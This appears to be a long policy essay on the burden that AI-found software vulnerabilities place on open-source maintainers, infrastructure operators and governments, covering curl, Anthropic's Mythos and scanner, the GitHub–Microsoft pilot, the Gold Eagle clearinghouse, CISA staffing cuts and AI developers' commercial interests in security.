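Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls the change part of a "survival strategy". Attackers can read these reports too, perhaps before a fix is ready, so some of the harm from the overload may fall on curl's users.

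### Linux, OpenSSL and others

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has a different problem with duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, its creator, wrote that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Each repeated report takes up maintainers' time without giving them new information. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes his advice to anyone who wants to be useful, which is to read the documentation and "create a patch too".

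Duplicate reports also undermine embargoes, the periods when reporters keep a flaw secret so maintainers can fix it. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, argues that embargoes are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the same flaw the next day. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him as saying that maintainers are gradually abandoning embargoes.

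OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, used to get around nine reports and enquiries a month. In August its team told Infosecurity Magazine that the figure had risen to roughly 70. Because that number includes questions, it measures how many messages the team receives, not how many flaws are found. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Git, have confirmed to Stenberg that they see the same trend as curl. In November, Evans (2026) wrote in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using GitHub's private reporting channel "at record scale".

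Nobody appears to have added up the hours or money spent. Applying ImageMagick's reading time to all 5,087 reports from Anthropic's programme gives a rough minimum of 2,500 to 5,100 hours. That is about one and a half to three years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time to write fixes. If curl's "hours to days" is more typical, the total is many times larger.

Generating findings costs far less than reviewing them. In his October talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security: an AI scan of one business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each came to $128,000 in labour. This is a vendor's example and concerns a private company's code, but maintainers describe the same imbalance.

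### The case for asking more of developers

The Atlantic Council's article argues that the companies releasing this flood of reports should help open-source projects cope with it. According to the article, programmes that find and disclose flaws without considering whether a project can respond are "likely to fail". It describes money as "a genuine start" and also calls for transparency and restraint from developers.

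Transparency means publishing data about the scans, such as the types of flaw, the cost of finding them and how maintainers respond. A company could combine and anonymise this data without exposing any unpatched project. By June, Anthropic had published details of 27 of the 1,611 entries in its ledger. By November it had listed about 95 CVE records by project and type of flaw, and it now defines each of its counts. These disclosures are an improvement, and without them outsiders like Garrity could not check the company's claims.

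Restraint means not using open-source projects as a test bed or to win business customers. The best evidence for this demand comes from maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In May the company admitted that its model was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Since then the average number of reports per project has risen from 5.7 to 7.5.

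However, holding reports back leaves bugs open to any attacker who finds them independently. Anthropic says that it and its partners have not yet reported many of the bugs they have confirmed, because they lack the capacity. Projects had already patched 18 flaws before hearing from Anthropic, which suggests that other people find such bugs too.

Curl would also benefit little if AI developers limited their own scanning. According to Garrity, Mythos produced five findings there: one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false reports. The other reports came mostly from people and companies using many different AI tools. For a project like curl, a developer's decisions about releasing capable models matter more than the number of reports the developer sends. In Shavell's terms, those decisions concern activity rather than care.

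### "These bugs already existed"

The obvious reply to the critics is that AI did not create the flaws. Stenberg, who has as much reason to complain as anyone, says that "These bugs already existed" and that "Fixing bugs is good". One of the flaws in curl's June release dated from March 2001, so users had been running it for more than 25 years.

AI developers did not create the vulnerabilities their tools find, since the flaws were already in the code. But finding them still puts a burden on maintainers, who have to do the work sooner than they otherwise would. Without AI, curl's team would probably have fixed many of these flaws eventually, a few at a time, and never found some of them. Now they have to fix them all within months, because an attacker with a similar tool could find them too. Users get safer software, but the work falls to maintainers, whom most users pay nothing.

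The reports have also become much better, at least those from AI developers' own programmes. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said that those from Anthropic, including raw output from the model, were as good as what people send and sometimes better. Maintainers can check a report at once if it includes a working exploit (code that uses the flaw). The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes Mythos scans of two of the foundation's projects as specific and well reasoned enough to be useful. However, Stenberg finds that higher-quality reports take longer to handle, because maintainers cannot dismiss them at a glance.

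AI developers also pay for some of the checking. Besides Anthropic's six firms, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week in June examining curl, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI. The review produced 22 issues. When Stenberg (2026) described the visit in his weekly letter of 12 June, curl's team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. The team still had to deal with the other 21.

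Sending maintainers a fix saves them more work than sending a bug report, because they don't have to write the fix themselves, though they still have to review it. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

### Anthropic's scanner

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects and emails the results to their maintainers, with a proposed fix when the model has one. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company as saying the reports come "without human review or triage".

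In an early test of Anthropic's AI security scans, penetration testers (people who attack systems with permission, to find weaknesses) assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anthropic said that only one was invalid. Of the rest, 85 met its criteria for disclosure and 11 were real but duplicated known issues. The company still warns that reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

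The scanner largely resolves the complaint that maintainers had no say. They have to apply, they can tell the model what to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave. Unvalidated findings carry no 90-day deadline. But the scanner shifts work onto maintainers instead of returning it to the developer. Anthropic had identified human validation as the bottleneck in its research, and the scanner speeds things up by leaving validation to the maintainers. It saves them the work of searching for bugs, which was never what took most of their effort.

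### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In a pilot code-named MDASH, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, including ImageMagick. Wolf and Cochran (2026) reported these figures in November in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

A Microsoft model scanned for flaws, and GitHub's security staff removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. According to 商傳媒, the manual checking took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

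The pilot's 56 per cent is impressive, given that projects had patched 12 per cent of the flaws in Anthropic's programme at about the same time. The comparison favours the pilot somewhat, because it had only six projects, all of which had already received money from a GitHub security fund. But the pilot shows how much of the work a developer can take back from maintainers. It removed duplicates, reproduced flaws and drafted fixes before maintainers saw anything. Much of this filtering doesn't need rare expertise. When Nesbitt (2026) ran AI scanners on curl in May, he could dismiss most of the output by comparing it with the project's published rules on what counts as a vulnerability.

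Doing the same for all 680 projects on Anthropic's list, at two days each, would take one person about 1,400 working days, or six years. If each project took all seven researchers two days, the total would be more than forty years of work for one person. Either would be a lot of work for volunteers but fairly little for a company that trains frontier models.

Maintainers have to do some of the work themselves, because they decide what goes into their project and are responsible for it afterwards. In the pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes had not yet reached a release, which may be a sign of how much work this is. A maintainer of Netty, a library for network programs and another of the six projects, said that fixing flaws, which depends on the maintainers' limited time, is now the hard part. At curl, however, the slow part is assessing the reports. A checked report with a draft fix may therefore save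 Netty's maintainers a good deal of work, while Stenberg's team would gain more from fewer and clearer reports.

Neither scheme yet reaches the projects in the most trouble. The six projects in the pilot were chosen from those that already had funding, and Anthropic says its scanner is for teams that can keep up with their serious reports and have time to investigate more.

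## What is being asked of hospitals, utilities and governments?

curl's maintainers could stop taking most vulnerability reports for a month in the summer. An infrastructure operator has less freedom, because it has to keep the water or the electricity flowing while it repairs the computers that control them. On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called on operators and governments to do much more of this repair work, and to do it soon.

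OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, as models around the world improve. Like OpenAI's policy paper, it says defenders have a brief window to fix old weaknesses before that happens. According to The Irish Times, its signatories include the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and the payment companies Visa and Mastercard, so some of them sell the kind of defence they recommend.

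### How the letter divides the work

The signatories give separate lists of duties to four groups. "Every organization" includes the developers themselves, so they have two lists.

| Group | What the signatories ask of it | What they say about money |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat defence like an urgent incident, fix the worst weaknesses and check the fixes, replace or upgrade old systems, demand more secure products | No source of funds |
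| Cybersecurity companies and technology partners | Test defences against the strongest AI, help operators install tools, share threat information, work with equipment manufacturers on patches | Tools should be "accessible", with no price |
| Governments | Coordinate defence and recovery, widen access to defensive AI, provide testing and hands-on support for hospitals, water utilities and local governments | Fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget |
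| Frontier AI companies | Give access to models, training and hands-on support, build monitoring tools, make AI agents traceable, invest in testing and verified fixes | "Significant funding", especially for operators with few resources |

The letter's signatories are asking for more than public money, since the developers among them accept that companies like theirs should pay too. But they put no figure on "significant". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments. The closest they come to a deadline is demanding that organisations put defence ahead of everything except critical business operations. The attackers are the only people they want governments to penalise.

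The open letter's lists differ in how easily anyone could hold a group to them. The list for every organisation mentions particular security practices, such as "least privilege", which means giving each user and program only the access it needs. An insurer could turn these practices into a checklist and inspect a hospital against it. Inspecting a developer for "significant funding" would be much harder. However, open letters are not contracts and few contain a budget, and a developer could make its own commitments elsewhere, as Anthropic did when it hired outside firms to check its findings.

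The signatories also don't ask developers to delay a model, limit what it can do or wait until hospitals are ready. They say the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities can be a "net positive", because no single company should control the future. In Shavell's terms, they ask developers to take some care and give victims a good deal of help, but not to reduce their level of activity.

### Public money without binding rules

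Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, objected on the day the letter appeared. JB Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, argued that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action also needs binding rules, independent oversight and accountability for the companies creating it. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* also quotes him complaining that the industry fought regulation and now asks for help "when the dangers they helped create come knocking".

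This demand for consistency is hard to refuse. A grave danger is a reason to consider every measure that might reduce it, including rules for developers, but we can't infer from its gravity which measures would work. Someone who expects most attackers to use foreign or open-weight models could accept Branch's premise and still think that rules for American developers would achieve little. A repaired hospital network, however, is harder to attack with any model. The signatories could have made this argument, but they did not discuss rules for developers, although some AI companies have called for regulation elsewhere.

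American federal policy has the imbalance that Branch describes. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives federal agencies 30 days to begin several kinds of defensive work. Developers get a voluntary framework for letting the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under the order, nothing in that framework authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

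### The work for an operator

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the controller that switches a town's water pumps on and off. The utility first has to find out whether it owns that controller and which version of the software it runs. The manufacturer then has to produce a patch, which may never happen if the product is old or an engineer built it for that one plant. If a patch arrives, someone should test it on spare equipment, because a bad one could stop the pumps. The utility can then take the controller out of service to install the patch, though it may have to wait for the next planned maintenance.

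Hospitals have a similar problem with medical devices. Scanners and infusion pumps run software that a regulator had to clear, and hospitals generally can't change it. Staff have to wait for the manufacturer's update, then take the machine out of use to install it. When a hospital has devices from dozens of manufacturers, keeping them secure involves as much list-keeping and phoning as technical work.

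Where patching would disrupt an essential service, the signatories ask operators to use compensating controls and verify that they work. These controls make a flaw harder to reach without removing it. A utility might move a pump controller to a separate network, block remote connections or monitor its traffic for anything odd. This advice is sensible, but unlike a patch, these controls need ongoing work after they are installed, such as reading monitoring alerts every night.

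Faster patching alone would not solve the problem. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches lagged behind exploits by seven days on average. If so, even an operator that installed every patch on the day it came out would have been exposed for about a week on average, and few operators come close to that speed. The article also reports that operators often lack information about how a flaw affects them, and that some cannot patch their custom-built industrial systems at all.

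Free access to a powerful model helps with only part of this. Suppose a scan of a small utility's systems produced 200 findings, and its one computer specialist needed half an hour to judge each, about the minimum for an ImageMagick maintainer. She would spend 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, before fixing anything. The signatories seem aware of this, since they repeatedly ask for hands-on support, which is probably the most valuable item in the letter for a small operator. It would also be the hardest for developers to supply, because giving a thousand utilities access to a model is much easier than sending each of them an engineer.

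The signatories don't estimate what their requests would cost an operator. Small operators would probably pay the most per customer, because much of the work is the same at any size. Suppose a water utility needs one more security specialist, at an invented cost of $100,000 a year. That comes to $50 per household for a utility serving 2,000 households, but 20 cents for one serving 500,000. A public utility normally recovers such costs through water bills or local taxes, so its customers would pay unless a government or a developer covered them.

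According to the letter, a town that runs its own waterworks has a duty as an organisation to make security an immediate priority, and as a local government it should get help from other governments. Nobody has promised that help, and whether the town gains or loses depends on it.

### Who gets help first

In April, four months before the open letter, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie asked who decides what gets defended first. Their essay, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, is about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. They object that a private company was deciding on its own which critical infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic has limited staff and money, so it will miss things. When it misses a flaw in software that runs a hospital or a power grid, they write,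 the consequences will fall on "people who never had a say".

Schneier and Lie regard the company's decision to hold Mythos back as evidence of seriousness, and they think it was sensible to start with the largest software vendors, but they worry about everyone else. Language models do best on material similar to their training data, which includes the Linux kernel, the major browsers and popular open-source projects. Schneier and Lie therefore expect Mythos to be weakest on industrial control systems, the firmware (built-in software) of medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the expertise that the model lacks.

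If Schneier and Lie are right, hospitals and utilities are in an awkward position, because the free scans would work best on software that already has the most people maintaining it and worst on pump controllers. They infer this from how models learn and offer no test on control systems, so it is only a plausible prediction. Axios reports that attackers apparently used an AI-generated script in a recent attack on American water systems, and experts told Axios that AI has sharply cut the time hackers need to learn how such systems work. This supports the fear that AI helps attackers, though one script doesn't show that the attack would have failed without AI.

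According to the essay, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This complicates the complaint about Anthropic's power. If these models are nearly as good as Mythos, an operator loses less by being outside Glasswing, but it also gains less from Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos away from attackers.

Someone has to choose who gets early access, and a public agency would also leave some people waiting, but voters and courts can hold an agency accountable. Under Trump's order, developers can work with the government to select the trusted partners who get early access. That would give the public an indirect say, but only if the developer agrees to take part. Schneier and Lie want access for academics and specialists, such as people who work on medical device security, along with independent audits and mandatory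 publication of overall performance figures.

Private schemes for repairing open-source software have mostly begun with large financial companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat backed one of them, Lightwell, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. The early adopters the magazine names are all banks or payment companies. Another scheme, Athena, began after the banks BNY and JPMorganChase asked the security company Chainguard for help with flaws they had found but could not fix. Athena's members receive repaired versions of software before the flaws become public. IBM has since offered one of Lightwell's services free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large non-governmental organisations and think tanks.

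Companies naturally serve their customers first, and a town's waterworks is unlikely to be an important customer. Yet it may run some of the same open-source code as a bank. During the weeks when Athena's members have a fix and others don't, the waterworks depends on nobody else finding the flaw.

### Gold Eagle

Governments broadly accept that the danger is urgent. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was transforming both attack and defence over "months", not years.

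Trump's order told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian agency for this work, to make security tools easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools could include the most capable AI models where appropriate. The order also told budget officials to look for existing grant money for applicants developing AI to detect vulnerabilities, so a utility that needs someone to install patches would not obviously qualify. All of these measures are subject to available appropriations, so Congress would have to provide any new money.

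The order's most visible result is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that the White House launched on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from CISA and other departments. When someone submits a flaw, software checks the report and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that reports that meet the standard open a case in VINCE, an existing system for coordinating disclosure. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center, part of a federally funded institute at Carnegie Mellon University, can then work on the case with the maker of the affected software.

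This could help overloaded maintainers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking findings, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". Others saw the most promise in telling operators which flaws matter to them and what they can do about them. Government agencies know far more than a water utility does about which targets foreign hackers are after.

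The White House (2026) says that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", but Moussouris says that the CERT Coordination Center lacks the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warns that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Most researchers will keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers, so Gold Eagle will probably receive only a small fraction of the reports.

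Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate, without directing companies to fix their flaws. At the launch, Congress had authorised legal protections for companies that share threat information only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

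The companies running the scans could do some of this work, as GitHub and Microsoft did in their pilot. If federal analysts do it for other companies' findings, the public pays for part of the clean-up. There is no new money for now, so the clean-up may be delayed.

Operators may get even less from Gold Eagle, which can tell a utility which patch to install first but doesn't supply anyone to install it. Tyler Fordham of the services company Dark Wolf says in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* that it must be something that "supports and funds defenders" and not another scheme for telling people what to fix.

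### The agency that shrank

CISA was weakened by staff losses when the letter appeared. About 1,000 people left in the first months of Trump's second term, and by the end of 2025 the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce (IBTimes UK, *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*). The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut its posts from 3,732 to 2,649. In August 2026 House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to find out what capabilities the agency had lost with those staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*).

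By then the administration had already proposed further cuts to CISA for 2027. Reports differ widely on the dollar amount but agree fairly well on the number of jobs. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports another $700 million in cuts, in line with AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, and perhaps 900 more layoffs. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* puts the reduction at $385 million and about 867 jobs. The dollar figures may differ because they are measured against different years' budgets.

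At a Senate hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that the proposed cuts included the programmes that warn utilities and states about threats. She said that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed the people affected. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, would not commit to seeking more money and said he did not necessarily believe that "more money means more security".

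Six days later the White House announced a hiring drive. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more, with the usual hiring limits waived. Even if all 600 stay, they would replace at most about 60 per cent of the roughly 1,000 who left. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that CISA's CI Fortify programme helps operators keep essential services going during major disruptions.

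AI developers did not cause these cuts. Trump officials justified shrinking CISA partly by alleging that its work on misinformation had involved censorship. The federal government tried to spend less for much of 2025 and 2026, which weakens the claim that developers have shifted the cost of defence onto governments, at least in the United States. The cuts make things worse for operators, because when a federal agency stops providing a service, the utility has to buy it or go without.

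### Old weaknesses

Defenders of the developers can say that much of this work was overdue. The signatories blame longstanding bugs, unpatched software, weak logins and security teams that have lacked resources for years. Axios also notes that water and power systems have long had vulnerabilities. Moussouris, who has no reason to favour AI companies, writes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the American government and most private organisations still lack the basics of handling vulnerabilities.

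As with the old bugs in curl, this settles who is to blame for the flaws but not who bears the cost. For years a neglected pump controller was fairly safe because few attackers would spend months learning how it worked. If AI cuts the months to days, the utility has to pay for protection it used to get free, even though its equipment is no worse.

The reply also doesn't absolve the signatories as a group, because Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and SAP all signed, and they sell software and equipment that hospitals and governments depend on. Some of the old insecure products are presumably theirs. The letter has no separate list for the makers of industrial and medical equipment, though they may be the cheapest cost avoiders for many of these flaws. It mentions them mainly as manufacturers that security companies should work with on patches.

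It would be fair to charge developers only for the costs that AI added. Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility had planned to replace a $1 million control system in 2034 and now has to do it in 2027. At 5 per cent interest, about $710,000 set aside in 2027 would have grown to $1 million by 2034. Buying early therefore costs about $290,000 extra, or more if the new system will also wear out seven years sooner. The utility would have paid the other $710,000 anyway. But a small utility that can't borrow needs the full $1 million in 2027, and if it can't raise the money, it will have to keep using the old system.

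## Does selling security products undermine the case for hardening?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the August letter, and all three earn money from security. A hospital that follows the letter's advice could easily become their customer.

### What the developers sell

Google's interest is the easiest to measure, because it has bought security companies. In 2022 it paid about $5.4 billion for Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. In March 2025, a month before DeepMind published its safety plan, it agreed to buy Wiz, whose software looks for weaknesses in companies' cloud systems. The announced price was $32 billion in cash, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) M&A Announcement summary* (2025). Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported in a quarterly filing that the purchase closed on 11 March 2026 for $29.5 billion after adjustments. It valued Wiz's customer relationships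 at $4.5 billion, more than the $3.6 billion it assigned to Wiz's patents and technology.

In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors that 90 per cent of the Fortune 100, America's largest companies by revenue, use Google Cloud Security. He also announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which works with CodeMender, the agent that sends free patches to open-source projects. Google sells both as part of AI Threat Defense. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, but that covers the whole cloud business and doesn't show how much came from security.

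Google also owns SynthID, a watermarking tool that is one of the examples in DeepMind's section on societal readiness. The same list includes EPIWATCH and community notes, which belong to other organisations, so it hardly seems meant to advertise Google's products. Still, if SynthID became the standard way to label AI content, other companies would depend on a system that Google controls.

Google competes with Anthropic in security, but as a part-owner and supplier it also gains from Anthropic's success. It has invested $13.3 billion in the company and committed up to $30 billion more, Fortune (2026) reports, and Anthropic has promised to buy at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google Cloud.

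Anthropic's main security venture is Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to a summary by AI Pulse (2026).

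Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period. Participants without credits pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a chunk of text, roughly a word). Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash. According to Notebookcheck, $2.5 million of it went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which support the security of open-source software, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

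OpenAI gives only vetted users its models' strongest security abilities, an approach called trusted access. Daybreak, which it unveiled on 12 May, builds on the company's earlier Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*. True Tech's *OpenAI launches AI-powered Daybreak cyber defense platform* describes three versions of GPT-5.5. Anyone can use the ordinary version, verified defenders get one that will analyse malicious software and check patches, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is for people authorised to test a system by attacking it.

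Gizmodo found two buttons at the top of Daybreak's page, "Request a vulnerability scan" and "Contact sales". OpenAI also invites security firms to build its models into products they sell.

### The objection in the critics' words

John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, said a developer that ships more capable models while warning of imminent disaster is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) quotes him and reports that most of the vendors that signed the August letter already sell AI security products. Gallagher accepts the letter's technical premise. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company sells security for connected devices.

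In the Scoop essay *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge*, the academic Binoy Kampmark wrote of Anthropic, "They manufacture the danger and the cure." He also compared the company's reasoning to the American case for the hydrogen bomb, that someone worse would build it if the United States did not. Daniel Stenberg of curl called Anthropic's decision to lock Mythos away an "amazingly successful marketing stunt".

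Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined in that April, likening Anthropic's handling of Mythos to selling a "bomb shelter" after building the bomb. His complaint applies about as well to OpenAI, which sells comparable access and launched Daybreak the following month, though that doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic.

None of these critics was discussing DeepMind's paper, and pointing to an interest doesn't refute anyone's claim. It does make the claim weaker evidence, because a company that profits from fear might give the same warning if the danger were small. Suppose that a threat is as likely to be real as not, and that a seller would warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. After the seller's warning, the chance that the threat is real rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. A tester with nothing to sell, who raised false alarms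 10 per cent of the time, would raise it to 90. (These numbers are invented.)

If developers' interest in selling security products has distorted what they say about hardening, we should find them overstating the threat, preferring remedies that people have to buy, keeping defenders dependent on them, and steering governments towards rules that suit them.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

In a draft blog post that leaked in March, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that the company also privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale attacks significantly more likely that year.

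The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, reports that the model completed 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which it has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

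AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete control, that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results, which came after Anthropic had supplied a newer version of Mythos.

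| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, May test | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May test | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

These results support Anthropic's description of what Mythos can do, but the claim that it is far ahead looks weaker. By May, GPT-5.5 had equalled the first Mythos result on The Last Ones. The newer Mythos did better, by six to three, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance a little under one time in five. Cooling Tower, which only Mythos had completed, is better evidence of a lead.

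Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes some of the early scepticism to confusion between two versions of Mythos. People who found Mythos no better than GPT-5.5 were describing an early version that was close to it, while Glasswing's participants had received a much stronger one.

AISI acknowledges that its tests had limits. The networks were small and had no staff watching for intruders, the attacker started with access, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. AISI's May measurements of how quickly models are improving rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its abilities.

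The May result on Cooling Tower is some evidence against Schneier and Lie's prediction that Mythos would be weakest on industrial systems. The evidence is weak because the simulation also includes ordinary office computers, and the April version of Mythos got stuck on those.

AISI might have interests of its own, since an agency that looks for dangers can expect a bigger budget when people worry about them. But it doesn't sell scans, and it published reasons to doubt its own results. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI's task was to find out whether Mythos was a real step up, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

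Some of the other threat figures come from companies that sell protection. CrowdStrike found that attackers had picked up 88 per cent of newly public sample exploits within 48 hours in the first half of 2026. Mandiant, which supplied the earlier figure on how far patches lag behind exploits, belongs to Google. These numbers may well be right, but they deserve more checking than an estimate from someone with no product to sell.

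The National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and CISA, three American agencies that don't sell security products, warned on 18 August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a type of Siemens industrial controller. They listed water utilities among the sectors at risk. The agencies described attackers doing reconnaissance and building capabilities, which is serious but well short of the "severe" fallout for economies and public safety that Anthropic says could follow.

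There is also some evidence for Stenberg's remark about marketing, because Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl. Code that people have inspected for years is a much harder target than AISI's undefended networks. Anthropic was broadly right about its model's skill, but it's still unclear how much harm the model would do to organisations with ordinary defences.

### Do cheap measures get equal weight?

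AISI concluded from its April test that organisations should install security updates regularly, control who has access to what, configure their systems properly and keep good logs. It pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that helps with these basics. None of these steps requires a frontier model, and an AI developer earns almost nothing when a hospital takes them.

The August letter does fairly well by this test because its advice to every organisation includes basics such as limiting permissions. The signatories that sell AI tools did not have to include this advice, much of which a reader could follow without buying anything from them.

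The developers' own programmes favour their products much more heavily. Anthropic put 25 times as much into credits for its model as into donations. The difference in real cost is probably smaller, because a dollar of credit costs Anthropic only the computing behind it, but recipients have to take this help as access to Mythos. OpenAI makes a similar pitch to security firms. In a press release reprinted in Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, the company warns that AI is changing cybersecurity faster than most organisations can respond, and offers its models as the way to close the gap.

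An operator may not need more scanning. Gallagher calls the current pace of repair in industrial settings "glacial". If he is right, finding flaws faster mostly adds to the backlog of repairs.

There is also reason to expect the cost of scanning to keep growing. AISI found that Mythos did better the more tokens it could use, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), concluded that defenders have to use more tokens finding ways into their systems than attackers will use exploiting them. His argument gives every organisation a strong reason to buy as much AI as it can afford.

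At Anthropic's listed prices, 100 million tokens cost $2,500 if the model only reads and $12,500 if it only writes. A utility that had Mythos attack its network ten times, using 100 million tokens each time, would pay between $25,000 and $125,000. The upper figure is more than the salary assumed for the extra security specialist in the earlier example, who could also install the patches.

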